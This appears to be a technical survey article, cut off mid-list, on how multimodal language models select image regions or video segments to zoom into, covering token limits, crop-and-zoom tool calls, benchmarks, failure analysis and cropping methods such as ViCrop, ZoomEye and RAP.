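# How Multimodal Models Choose Where to Look in Images and Video, and How the Choice Fails

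## How a multimodal model takes in an image or a video

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images or video as well as text. People use such models to read scanned forms, answer questions about photographs, operate a computer from screenshots, or find a moment in a long recording. In the simplest design, called one-pass perception, the whole picture is encoded once and the model answers from that encoding. In select-then-perceive, the model chooses a region of the image or a segment of the video based on the question, obtains a new, closer encoding of it, and possibly repeats this before answering. Most of the research on select-then-perceive dates from 2025 and 2026. The method helps with questions that depend on a small part of a large image, but it also adds new errors, because a model can zoom in on the wrong place or cite a place that had nothing to do with its answer.

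### From pixels to visual tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. An image has to be converted into the same form. In the standard design, which *Mini-o3* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces back to the early open vision-language models, a vision encoder and a projector do the conversion. The encoder divides the image into a grid of small squares, called patches, and computes a vector for each patch, taking the rest of the image into account. The projector then converts those vectors into the format that the language model expects. Each resulting vector is called a visual token, and the language model processes it in the same sequence as the words of the question.

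Early open models used a fixed number of visual tokens per image. The encoder used in *V\** (Wu and Xie, 2023) took in 224 × 224 pixels and produced 256 tokens, whether the original was a thumbnail or a poster scanned at 8,000 pixels across. *Divide, Conquer and Combine* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) notes that shrinking a large image to such a size distorts and blurs it. A common remedy, which the paper also describes, is to cut the image into tiles, encode each tile separately and join the results. The token count then grows with the image, but only up to a limit.

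Commercial models have limits too. OpenAI publishes its rule. Its recent models cover an image with patches of 32 × 32 pixels:

patches = ⌈width / 32⌉ × ⌈height / 32⌉

GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, accepts up to 2,500 patches of 32 × 32 pixels per image at the "high" setting. An image of 2048 × 2048 pixels would need 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches, so the service first shrinks it to 1600 × 1600, which needs 50 × 50 = 2,500. Anthropic counts one token per 28 × 28 pixels and allows its Claude models 1,568 tokens per image, or 4,784 for those in its high-resolution tier. Google's *Media resolution* guide gives a maximum of 1,120 tokens for an image at "high". These token counts are not directly comparable because the patches differ in size. In pixels, the OpenAI limit is about 2.6 million and the two Anthropic limits are about 1.2 and 3.8 million, while an ordinary phone photograph has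 12 million or more.

The limit exists because visual tokens cost money, take time to process, and share the model's context window (the total amount of input it can handle at once) with everything else. Lai and colleagues started from the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images of up to about 12 million pixels. At 28 × 28 pixels per token, two images of that size nearly fill the 32,000 tokens of context they had available. The team therefore cut the maximum to 2 million pixels per image, which made each view coarser but let the model take many more views.

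The newest systems have a much higher limit. At its default setting, "original", GPT-6 Astra keeps an image at full size and accepts up to 30,000 patches, or about 31 million pixels. The service rejects anything larger. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6000 × 6000 image, which comes to 35,344 patches at full size and 2,500 at "high". How much an image is shrunk therefore depends partly on what users of these models are willing to pay. Most published experiments on cropping, however, used smaller open-weight models with lower patch limits, so their results may not carry over to the newest systems.

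Video makes the problem far worse. An hour of film at 25 frames a second has 90,000 frames, which is more than 22 million tokens even at a modest 250 per frame. Models therefore usually sample frames at even intervals and encode each one as a small image. *From Structure to Synergy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of perception in multimodal models, describes how one such system, TimeChat, extracts tokens from each frame, ties them to the frame's timestamp, and slides a window along the sequence to relate the frames to each other. With timestamps in the input, a model can state when something happened, or request a stretch of the video by its start and end times. Anything that happens entirely between two sampled frames is missing from the input, and with 64 frames from an hour, the gaps last almost a minute.

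### The select-then-perceive loop

In one-pass perception, the encoder finishes its work before the model writes its first word. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, describe this as encoding the image once, as a fixed sequence of visual tokens, with no explicit loop between perceiving and acting. They note that the model can still shift its attention among these tokens as it reasons, so one-pass perception can still be selective. But attention can only use what the encoder kept. If shrinking the image blurred a line of print into a gray smear, attention can't recover the letters.

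In select-then-perceive, the model goes back for them. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) uses this question in training: what is written on the label at the corner of a yellow fabric, on the fourth shelf of the cabinet on the left? A typical run goes as follows.

1. The model receives the question and an overview, which is the whole image, shrunk to fit the token limit.
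2. It writes some reasoning. The overview is good enough to place the cabinet and a patch of yellow on one shelf, though the label is illegible.
3. It outputs a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format, with the coordinates of a rectangle around the fabric. For a video, the call contains a start time and an end time.
4. Software outside the model cuts that rectangle out of the original file, enlarges it, and passes it through the encoder. The new visual tokens join the sequence, after the overview and the reasoning so far.
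5. The model reasons again, now with both the overview and the crop as input. It may request another rectangle, perhaps because the crop cut the label in half, or it may answer.

*Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (Sarch, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle as a chain of reasoning, zooming, cropping and more reasoning. The cycle ends when the model answers or, in practice, when it reaches a limit on turns or context length. Not every question needs the later steps. In the training data of *VisReason* (2025), each round contains a short description of the scene, a box only where a closer view is needed, and an explanation of why that region is enough.

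The tool in step 4 is usually called crop-and-zoom, and a call to it is short. In the format that Lai and colleagues use, it looks like this (the numbers are invented):

```
{"bbox_2d": [0.10, 0.60, 0.20, 0.70], "source": "original image"}
```

The four numbers give the left, top, right and bottom edges of the rectangle as fractions of the image's width and height. The "source" field names the picture to cut from, either the original or an earlier crop, so the model can zoom in further on a region it has already enlarged. On a photograph of 6000 × 6000 pixels, this call returns a region of 600 × 600 pixels, which took up only 160 × 160 pixels in a 1600 × 1600 overview. The added detail comes from the original pixels, not from the enlargement.

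Some systems have a separate marker for each kind of action, while others use a single generic marker around structured text that names the tool, according to *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Dong and colleagues also offer tools that rotate or flip the image, or draw points and lines on it, and they allow one call per turn.

### Choosing evidence and reading it

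Grounding means tying a statement or an answer to the region or moment that supports it. For the label on the shelf, the grounding is the rectangle around the label. To answer correctly, the model has to choose the right rectangle and then read what it contains, which are different skills.

*InSight-o3* (2025) uses one model to reason about the question and describe what it needs, and another to find the region and return a crop. In the paper's examples of failed searches, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B did the searching. After several failures, the reasoning model, GPT-5-mini, stopped searching, relied on its own perception of the image and answered wrongly. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the failure occurs.

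The paper also grades crops. The best tightly enclose the target and its relevant context, the middle grade includes too much around them, and the worst miss or cut off something that matters. Including too much is the lesser fault because the crop still contains the answer. Dong and colleagues built this into the score they use for training, where missing part of the target counts ten times as much as including an equal area of unneeded image.

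*Thinking with images* (2025), OpenAI's announcement that its o3 and o4-mini models could zoom in on images, lists as a limitation that the models can misinterpret an image even when their tool calls are correct. A search failure is an error that occurs because the evidence never came into view at a readable size. A recognition failure is an error that occurs even though the right region was in view and large enough to read. Better search does not help a model that misreads a clear crop. A box printed beside an answer does not show that the model found the right evidence or read it correctly. The box marks what the model presents as its evidence, but the model may have produced the answer without using it.

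### Where the idea comes from

The idea that seeing involves choosing is much older than language models. The psychologist Alfred Yarbus, in the book *Eye Movements and Vision*, showed that people's eyes take different paths over the same painting when they have different tasks. Two 1988 papers applied the idea to machines. Ruzena Bajcsy, in "Active Perception", treated perception as a problem of controlling the sensor as well as processing its data. Aloimonos, Weiss and Bandyopadhyay, in "Active Vision", worked out what that control makes possible. Some classic problems, such as recovering an object's shape from its shading, have no unique solution for a passive observer and, as Zhang and colleagues recount, become well-posed once the observer can control its sensors. A model that crops a photograph has less control, because it cannot view the object from another side and every pixel it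 could obtain is already in the file. It can choose only which pixels reach the encoder, and at what size. That is closer to a later argument, "animate vision", which defended directed gaze as a way to save computation.

Wu and Xie brought guided search to multimodal models in December 2023. In their system, SEAL, an answering model first determines whether the overview is enough. If it isn't, the model lists the objects it needs, and a search procedure, V\*, looks for each one. A separate search model tries to locate the object in the whole image. If its confidence is too low, it falls back on a heatmap of where the object might be. If the heatmap shows nothing definite, V\* queries the search model for the object's most likely location and maps that instead. V\* then cuts the image into quarters, ranks them by the heatmap and repeats the process on the most promising one, until it finds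 the object or the pieces become too small. The crops and their coordinates go into a "visual working memory" with the question and the overview, and the answering model works from that. When V\* doesn't find an object, the memory records that the object does not exist in the image, so the answer may rest on a false premise if the search missed it.

SEAL scored 75.4% on Wu and Xie's own test, with a language model of only 7 billion parameters. GPT-4V, a far stronger model, scored 55.0%, and people scored 99.0%. SEAL's answering model scored 45.0% with no crops, about 62% or 63% with crops from off-the-shelf object detectors, and 75.4% with crops from V\*, so better choice of crops alone added about 13 points. V\* took 4.65 search steps on average, against 6.62 for the best unguided strategy. Wu and Xie had trained it on common objects, and it often failed to locate items in diagrams.

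OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, announced in April 2025, needed no separate search model. OpenAI presented them as its first models to crop, zoom and rotate images within their own chain of reasoning. In OpenAI's example of a photographed notebook, o3 zooms in, finds the handwriting upside down, rotates the picture and crops the part it needs. OpenAI reported 95.7% on the V\* test. Both models are now deprecated, but open-weight projects such as Mini-o3 tried to reproduce their approach, mostly through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

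### Four test sets

Four collections of questions recur throughout the research.

- V\*Bench, from Wu and Xie, has 191 multiple-choice questions on photographs averaging 2246 × 1582 pixels, 115 of them about an attribute of one object, such as its color, and 76 about the relative position of two.
- HR-Bench, from Wang and colleagues, has 200 multiple-choice questions, half about a single object and half about several, on 8K images and again on 4K versions cropped around the objects in question.
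- VisualProbe, from Lai and colleagues, has about 500 open-ended test questions at three levels of difficulty, with small targets among many distracting objects.
- MME-RealWorld-Lite, as its Hugging Face page describes it, takes up to 50 questions per task from MME-RealWorld, a set of 29,429 questions on street scenes, charts, satellite images and the like.

The same percentage means different things on each of these benchmarks. Blind guessing scores 36% on V\*Bench and close to 0% on open-ended VisualProbe questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without training in zooming, scores 75.5% on V\*Bench and 23.9% on the hard level of VisualProbe. People score only 87% on HR-Bench. *MME-RealWorld* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is less about tiny objects than its reputation suggests, because it allows the object in question to cover up to a tenth of the image, so some objects can be quite large.

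A benchmark with large images does not always test fine detail. *Scaling Vision Pre-Training to 4K Resolution* (2025) sampled several benchmarks and checked by hand the lowest resolution at which a person could still answer. For V\*Bench it was mostly around 1K, well below the size of the images. A model with a high token limit may therefore do well there without zooming, and part of the gain that smaller models get from cropping on V\*Bench probably reflects their low token limits. VisualProbe is a harder test of search, but it is small. *Self-Prophetic Decoding to Unlock Visual Search in LVLMs* (2026) lists 141, 268 and 106 questions for its three levels, so in the smallest level one answer changes the score by almost a point.

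## Why small details are lost in one pass

### How much of the image one token covers

A 4K image, 3840 × 2160 pixels, has about 8.3 million pixels. If a model encodes it as 1,024 visual tokens, each token covers 8,100 pixels, a square of 90 × 90. If the model instead uses the same 1,024 tokens for a region a quarter as wide and a quarter as high, 960 × 540 pixels, each token covers a square of about 22 × 22.

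A printed label 30 pixels high in that image would be only a third of a token high in the overview, so the tokens containing it would consist mostly of background. In the crop, it would be one and a third tokens high. The overview also has less detail for the encoder to process. At 28 × 28 pixels per token, for instance, the software has to shrink each 90 × 90 square of the original to 28 × 28 before encoding, which removes about nine-tenths of the pixels. Capital letters 15 pixels high in the original would reach the encoder less than 5 pixels high in the overview, compared with almost 19 in the crop.

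Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, put the calculation into one formula:

S = m × s / t

S is the number of tokens the target spans per side, m is the target's size in original pixels, s is the scale at which the image reaches the model, and t is the side length of a token in pixels. For the label, S is 0.33 in the overview and 1.33 in the crop.

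The number of tokens rises with the square of S. To give the label 1.33 tokens per side without choosing a region, the model would have to encode the whole image with 16 times as many tokens, or 16,384. Sixteen crops that together cover the image would use the same number. The model can use one crop instead of sixteen only because it has some information about which sixteenth of the image to look at.

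The S required depends on the model. Shi and colleagues gave models a picture of a symbol and asked for the position of every match in a larger image. The S at which a model found half of the targets ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28 across models. Newer models need less. Gemini 3.8 needed an S of 0.76 to reach 0.9 on both recall (the share of targets found) and precision (the share of reported positions that were right), while Gemini 4 needed 0.29 with the same number of tokens per image. Gemini 4 might therefore spot the label in the overview, but reading it is probably harder, because that requires telling letters apart and not just matching a shape.

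### Accuracy and target size

In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) measured how the size of the area containing the answer affects accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. They grouped 4,370 questions by the share of the image that this area covers: small (under 0.5%), medium (0.5% to 5%) and large (5% or more). They asked each question with the image alone, then with the image plus a crop around the answer, resized to the model's full input size. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

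| Model | Small, no crop | Medium, no crop | Large, no crop | Small, with crop | Medium, with crop | Large, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12 | 20 | 36 | 56 | 52 | 46 |
| InstructBLIP | 22 | 31 | 45 | 70 | 62 | 53 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39 | 48 | 51 | 70 | 65 | 57 |
| Qwen-VL | 56 | 65 | 69 | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 73 | 69 | 76 | 81 | 72 |

Without a crop, every model did worse on small text than on medium text. The drop was steepest for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which had not trained on TextVQA. But the questions in each size group probably differ in more than text size, because with the crop, four of the five models did better on text that had been small than on text that had been large. Comparing the same questions with and without the crop avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that small size causes errors. However, the crop both enlarges the text and shows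 the model where it is.

### Attention on the right place

To find out which of the two mattered, Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention the model gave each part of the image as it began its answer. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each token contributes to the next word. Some image patches get high weights whatever the question, so the team divided each patch's weight by the weight it got when the model was given a fixed instruction to describe the image. They then added up the results inside the correct rectangle and divided the total by the average total for all rectangles of the same size. A ratio of 1 would mean the model had no preference for the correct place.

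In the four open models, the ratio was well above 1 in most layers, and it was about as high when the answer was wrong as when it was right. In one of the team's examples, BLIP-2 was asked about a word in a photograph and answered "ama" instead of "moma". The team concluded that the models' errors on small details come mostly from failing to perceive them, not from failing to locate them.

The ratio is an average over questions, and a value above 1 shows only that the right place got more weight than a typical rectangle, not that it got the most. The finding also covers only details that are too blurred to read but still visible enough in the overview to attract attention. The team noted that resizing may remove the object completely from the larger images of V\*Bench, so for those they computed the attention map from separate blocks of the image. Methods that choose a crop from the attention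 weights are based on this finding.

### The same test on newer models

GPT-4o was the newest model in that study. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested seven models from 2026 with something like an optometrist's chart. Each image showed a random five-character code on a plain gray background, with a thick red ring around it so the models didn't have to search for it. They varied the height of the letters and the size of the background, and recorded the smallest letters each model could read half the time.

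On a background 1,024 pixels wide, the smallest letters each model could read were at most 6 pixels high. On one 8,000 pixels wide, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 12.0 pixels high instead of 4.2, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at its default resolution needed 13.2 instead of 4.2. The letters were the same, and only the amount of shrinking had changed. Claude's newer size limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side on large images as its older one, so if shrinking were the whole cause, the height of the smallest readable letters should differ by the same factor between the two limits. On the 8,000-pixel background, it differed by a factor of 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet 5.5, but on a 4,096-pixel background the factor was only about 1.55 for both.

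Models can lose small details even when the image is not shrunk. The service hosting the open model Qwen3.8-27B left the three smaller backgrounds at full size, yet the smallest letters the model could read still grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels. The token count can also be a poor guide to how much detail a model keeps. Gemini uses about the same number of tokens for small and huge images, but Vohra and Xu found that each token carried more detail on a large image. They estimate that Gemini keeps about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels on the long side at its default setting, more than 28-pixel tokens would imply.

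The team also asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in real photographs, taken from V\*Bench, HR-Bench and MME-RealWorld-Lite. Sending the overview with up to nine overlapping tiles from the original raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 points for the Claude and Gemini models. Sonnet 5.5 went from 72.4% to 83.5%. Letting the model name one region and then sending that region with the overview worked about as well. Sonnet reached 81.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 68.1% to 83.0%. Newer models therefore still lose small details in one pass, at least at these settings and with little reasoning.

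Tiles helped even on the 304 questions where Claude received the photograph at full size, adding 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Vohra and Xu think the object helps more when it fills more of the image. Shi and colleagues point to a related cause, the amount a model has to search and report in one call. When they packed eight tiles of an architectural drawing into a single call to GPT-5.6, at the same number of tokens per target, recall fell from 0.77 to 0.47.

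### Coverage times resolution

A smaller crop shows more detail but is more likely to miss the target. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, express this trade-off as a product. They represent what the model believes about the target's location as a probability spread over the image. The chance that a crop d makes the target visible is then

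J(d) = (probability that the target lies inside d) × φ(d)

The first factor is coverage. The second, φ(d), is resolution, the chance that the model can make out the target at that size. Liu and colleagues model φ(d) as an S-shaped function of B / A(d), the number of tokens available divided by the area of the crop. It is near 0 when each token covers too much area, then rises steeply and levels off near 1 as each token covers less.

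Accuracy may drop sharply once image resolution falls below a threshold. In *VisualDeltas* (2026), the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed between 66.6% and 68.0% as the images shrank to 40% of their original resolution, then fell to 56.5% at 20% and 33.4% at 10%. Accuracy changed more gradually in the symbol tests of Shi and colleagues, so the threshold is not equally sharp for every task.

This example applies the product to the 30-pixel label, with 1,024 tokens per view. The coverage and resolution values are invented, for a model that has seen the overview and has a fair idea of where the label is.

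| Crop | Original pixels per token | Label height in tokens | Coverage | Resolution | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, 1920 × 1080 | 45 × 45 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Medium, 960 × 540 | 22 × 22 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Tight, 480 × 270 | 11 × 11 | 2.67 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.34 |

The medium crop works best. The label is already readable at that size, so the tight crop gains just 8 points of resolution while losing more than half of the coverage. As a rule of thumb, the best crop is about the largest one in which the target is still readable.

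If the model has no information about where the label is, coverage equals the crop's share of the image, which is 1/4, 1/16 or 1/64. The products fall to 0.11, 0.06 and 0.02, so the wide crop is now the best choice, though all three products are low.

### Why two looks can be worth more than their sum

Suppose the model has a 0.05 chance of reading the label in the overview and about a 0.06 chance of reading it in a medium crop placed at random. If the model uses the overview to place the crop, the chance rises to 0.72. The overview doesn't show what is printed on the label, but it shows where the label is, so the model can place the crop there and read the print.

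Liu and colleagues call this the "information cliff". Picking whichever look seems most useful right now can fail here, although it is reasonable in the many problems where each measurement adds less than the one before. A model that compares looks one at a time can skip a wide view because it is too coarse to read, even though everything afterwards depends on it.

The product J(d) has the same weakness, since it scores a single look. The team derived it by assuming that the target's location and the answer are independent, so a look that reveals only the location adds nothing to the score. Some versions of their search procedure, FOVEA, address this by planning one step ahead. Most systems start with an overview, so they get past the first cliff without planning. The problem returns when the target is invisible even in the overview, as a small building in an aerial photograph may be. The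 model then needs an intermediate view that narrows the search but is too coarse to answer from.

### Where the formula's assumptions fail

The derivation depends on two further assumptions about the model. The first, calibrated visibility, is that the model can detect whether it has resolved the target in a given view. Liu and colleagues tested something close to this on 50 questions about aerial images by asking the model whether a crop contained enough to answer the question. Crops with the evidence averaged a score of 0.63. Crops of irrelevant regions averaged 0.19, whether the team had chosen them at random or to look plausible. The scores help distinguish useful crops from irrelevant ones, but they are far from the near-certainty that the assumption requires.

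Vohra and Xu found that it also depends on the model and the question. The models rarely claimed to have read printed codes that were too small to read. For photographs, they looked at questions that a model got right with tiles and wrong without them, so the full photograph had most likely lost the detail. Every question let the model answer that the image did not show enough detail, and the Claude and Gemini models chose that option in about half of these cases. In the other half, the Gemini models always stated a confidence of 70 or more out of 100, so 43% to 48% of all their cases were confident wrong answers, compared with 5% to 9% for the Claude models. The assumption is therefore a fair approximation for the Claude models in this test and a poor one for the Gemini models.

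The other assumption, the ideal observer, is that a model will answer correctly if the target is in view at a readable size. This is false. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a human-marked crop clearly shows four orange rectangular structures, but the model confidently counts three. They needed the assumption to make the planning tractable, and they point out that a model can be certain after a clear view and still be wrong.

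The resolution factor is also too simple. It depends on the area of the crop but not on the size of the target, although a crop that is good enough for a bus may be useless for its license plate. It also leaves out clutter, which lowered recall in the experiment with packed tiles. And more detail does not always help. When Shi and colleagues sent 14 large drawings to GPT-5.6 in its high-resolution mode, each target got more tokens, but F1, a score that combines recall and precision, fell from 0.89 to 0.33. They attribute the drop to how the model processes that kind of input. The formula is still useful for comparing crops of the same image for the same question, but it does not reliably estimate the chance of a right answer.

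### Does it help to know the question first?

People's eye movements depend on their task, as Yarbus showed. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to know the question before looking. They took 960 questions from ten benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers. They varied whether people saw the question before or after the image, and whether they saw the image for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they wanted. Eighty milliseconds is enough to get the gist of a scene but generally too short to move the eyes. The table gives the accuracy of the 100 online participants.

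| Time with the image | Question only after the image | Question before the image as well |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| As long as they wanted | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Knowing the question helped people mainly when they could act on it by looking elsewhere. It added 5.2 points when they could look around, but only 1.8 points after a brief glimpse, with an interval that extends down to zero.

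On the 96 questions from V\*Bench, people scored 48.0% after a glimpse, about what guessing would give, and only 60.6% when they knew the question and had unlimited time. Wu and Xie had reported 99.0% for people on the full test. One likely reason for the gap is that people in this study could not zoom, and the images were at most 6.7 inches wide on their screens. Kang and colleagues suggest that the targets may have been too small to make out. A person with a single fixed view has the same limit as a model with a coarse overview. However, at least three in five people in every condition answered one particular question incorrectly, while 13 of 14 models that combine image tokens with a language model answered it correctly.

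The evidence on whether access to the question helps is less direct for models. The study compared those 14 models with six "dual encoders", which turn the image into a vector without access to the question and choose the answer whose text vector fits it best. The dual encoders scored 57% to 64%, and the 14 models scored 66% to 94%. The two groups also differ in size and training, so Kang and colleagues made a closer comparison using one image encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14. It scored 60.0% as part of a dual encoder, and 68.9% and 72.1% when the language models of LLaVA-1.5 (7 and 13 billion parameters) processed its visual tokens together with the question. The higher scores are consistent with a benefit from combining image and question, but the language models also bring other abilities.

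HumanVQA also tested using the question before encoding. A separate model, CLIP ViT-B/16, chose one of 14 windows of the image to match the question, and two dual encoders received only that window. Their accuracy did not change. A better way of choosing the window might have helped, so the paper limits its conclusion to crops chosen this way. HumanVQA therefore shows a clear gain for people who know the question first, but it does not show that a model gains from choosing a crop by the question.

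Much of HumanVQA does not depend on fine detail. When Kang and colleagues cut the maximum number of visual tokens for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 80-fold, from 1,280 to 16, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 76.1%. Average accuracy on such a benchmark can hide a large loss on the few questions that depend on a small target.

### Telling search failures from recognition failures

When a model gives a wrong answer about a detail, an oracle crop can help find the cause. A person marks the region that contains the evidence, and the model answers again using the overview and a crop of that region, taken from the original file and enlarged to a readable size. If the answer is now right, the error was a search failure, because the model had not seen the evidence at a readable size. If the answer is still wrong, the error was a recognition failure.

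Under this definition, a search failure includes cases where the model attended to the right part of the overview but never got a closer view. Zhang and colleagues call this a limitation of perception, not localization, which fairly describes what happened inside the model, but cropping is still the remedy.

On small text in their TextVQA results, BLIP-2 was wrong 88% of the time, and the human-marked crop cut that to 44%. GPT-4o was wrong 34% of the time, and the crop cut that to 24%. By this measure, search failures accounted for about half of BLIP-2's errors but less than a third of GPT-4o's.

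Better search can also expose recognition failures that poor search had hidden. Liu and colleagues let a model choose among candidate crops for 50 questions about aerial images. With 3 candidates, it gave 25 wrong answers, and in all 25 the right region was not among the candidates. With 27 candidates spread more widely, the number of these errors fell to 7. But accuracy rose only from 50% to 54%, because the model now chose the right region and still answered wrongly in 13 cases. In 3 others, it chose the wrong region although the right one was available.

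One answer corrected by a crop proves little, because answers vary from run to run and a guess on a multiple-choice question may be right. In the tests by Vohra and Xu, adding tiles turned a right answer into a wrong one on 8 to 37 questions per model, so the test is more reliable over many questions or several runs. The crop should also come with the overview, because a model can't tell what is to the left of a label from the label alone. Some errors are neither kind of failure. If the letters are only 2 pixels high in the original file, no crop will make them readable, and the correct answer is that they can't be read.

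## Choosing a region without retraining the model

An oracle crop requires a person who already knows where the evidence is. In ordinary use, software has to find the region, and much of the information it needs can come from the model itself. ViCrop, ZoomEye, RAP and FOVEA all find the region without changing the model's weights. Depending on the method, the signal used to choose it is attention weights, yes-or-no answers, a similarity score from a second model, or the rectangle the model requests from a crop tool.

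### Cropping from the model's own attention

Zhang and colleagues found that attention favored the right place even when the answer was wrong. They based three cropping methods on this finding, together called ViCrop. Each method computes an importance map, a grid with one number for every image patch, and crops the image where the numbers are high.

- Relative attention reuses the adjusted attention weights from that study. This takes two passes through the model, one with the question and one with the fixed instruction.
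- Gradient-weighted attention replaces the second pass with a gradient, which measures how much the model's confidence in the first token of its answer would change if a given attention weight rose slightly. The method multiplies each weight by its gradient and sets negative gradients to zero.
- The pure-gradient method ignores attention and measures how strongly each pixel affects the same confidence. Flat areas such as blue sky sometimes get high values, so it masks out regions without edges.

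The software then uses the map to choose a rectangle. It slides windows of six sizes across the map, from one to two times the model's input size, and keeps the position with the highest total for each size. From these six, it picks the window whose total exceeds the totals at neighboring positions by the most. A window that is much too small or too large would have nearly the same total if it moved slightly, so this rule tends to reject both kinds. The model receives the enlarged crop along with the whole image.

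Automatic cropping raised the TextVQA accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) from 47.8% to 55.2% with relative attention, 56.1% with gradient-weighted attention and 51.7% with pure gradients. A human-marked crop raised it from about 47% to 64%, averaged over the three size groups in the earlier TextVQA table, so the best automatic crop achieved roughly half of that gain.

ViCrop adds little computing time. On a workstation GPU, relative attention added 1.16 seconds for LLaVA-1.5, which takes 0.17 seconds to generate each answer token. The added time does not grow with the length of the answer. But the method needs the model's internal weights or gradients, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide.

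ViCrop also returns only one window, and Zhang and colleagues found that it struggled to improve answers about relations and counts. The quality of its map depends on how the image is encoded. On V\*Bench, relative attention raised accuracy from 42.4% to 62.3% when the team computed the map from separate blocks of the image, but only to 47.6% when they computed it from the whole image. On HR-Bench, ViCrop added about 10 points to LLaVA-1.5's accuracy with the 4K images but less than 4 with the 8K versions of the same scenes.

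### Searching a tree of smaller regions

The HR-Bench figures for ViCrop come from *ZoomEye* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which proposed looking at the image several times instead of once. Like V\*, ZoomEye cuts the image into quarters and searches the promising ones. It searches with the same model that answers the question, whereas V\* needs a specially trained search model.

1. The model lists the objects that the question depends on, following a few worked examples. For "Is the dog to the left of the cat?", these are the dog and the cat.
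2. The software treats the image as a tree. The whole image is the root, and any region larger than the encoder's input size splits into four equal quarters.
3. For each new region, the model answers two yes-or-no questions: whether the object is there, and whether it might turn up on zooming in further. The software converts the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" into scores between −1 and 1 and combines them into a priority.
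4. The software opens the region with the highest priority anywhere in the tree, so it can abandon a disappointing branch and return to another.
5. In each opened region, the model answers a third question, whether it can answer now. The search stops when that score reaches a threshold, which is 0.8 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.6 for newer models. If the search runs long, the threshold falls step by step.
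6. The software draws one rectangle around everything it found, and the model answers from that region. Newer models also receive the whole image.

For a question such as "How many dogs are there?", the search covers the top levels of the tree and keeps every region that seems to contain a dog, rather than stopping at the first one.

The priority in step 3 should give more weight to the "might turn up" answer near the root, where small objects are invisible, and to the "is there" answer further down. The formula printed in the paper shifts the weight in the opposite direction, so anyone rebuilding ZoomEye should check the published code.

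The search raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy from 75.4% to 90.6% on V\*Bench and from 59.8% to 69.3% on HR-Bench 8K. On V\*Bench, the model answered 93.5% of questions correctly when the final rectangle covered at least half of the target, and 54.5% when it did not. Judging by these figures, the search covered at least half of the target in about nine out of ten questions.

The search opened 8.2 regions on average. Opening a region usually adds four more to score, and scoring each one takes two questions, so a single answer probably takes several dozen short calls to the model. Splitting regions into 16 parts instead of 4 reduced the average to 5.0, but the model must then score 16 parts for each region it splits, so the total work may not fall. The software also needs the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No", not just the text of its answer.

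Cutting an image at fixed positions can split the evidence. In one example, the boundary between two pieces ran through the date "08-26", and ZoomEye kept only part of the date. Shen and colleagues consider the method less suitable for documents, where layout and reading order matter, and left diagrams and tables out of their tests.

### Retrieving tiles

A top-down search has to make its first choices from the coarsest view. *Retrieval-Augmented Perception* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called RAP that starts from small tiles instead. It adapts a technique from text search, in which software finds the relevant passages in a large collection and gives only those to the language model.

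The software cuts the image into tiles sized for a separate retrieval model, which converts the question and each tile into vectors and scores each tile by its similarity to the question. The software then builds a smaller image from the highest-scoring tiles, leaving out every row and column of the grid that has no selected tile. The selected tiles keep their order from left to right and top to bottom, although the distances between them may shrink. The multimodal model answers from this smaller image instead of the original.

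The main difficulty is choosing how many tiles to keep. A question about several objects needs more tiles than a question about one, but extra tiles make the collage large and blurry again. RAP tries keeping 25%, 50% and 75% of the tiles and can repeat the process on the results. It scores each collage by the similarity of its tiles and by the model's confidence that the collage is enough to answer from. RAP gives that confidence more weight as the collage shrinks, because the model is unreliable on the large early versions. The search ends when the confidence passes 0.6, or after 200 steps.

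On HR-Bench 8K, RAP raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 33.0% to 72.3% on questions about one object, but only from 31.3% to 35.3% on questions about several. Without the search for the number of tiles, LLaVA-1.6-7B's accuracy on questions about several objects fell from 44.2% to 30.0% when the tiles kept their relative positions, and to about 26% when they did not.

RAP needs a second model to retrieve image regions, and the retriever that Wang and colleagues used has 3.34 billion parameters. RAP was still faster than ZoomEye in their test with LLaVA-1.5-13B, answering 4.2 questions a minute while ZoomEye answered 3.3. On MME-RealWorld, RAP raised accuracy by 10.3 points for license plates, but accuracy improved little on tasks with diagrams and tables, and fell on some of them.

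### Rescoring the crop that the model requests

Many newer models can call a crop tool themselves. FOVEA, from Liu and colleagues, treats each call as a first guess. Software intercepts the call before it runs and proceeds as follows.

1. Take the rectangle that the model requested. This is the seed crop.
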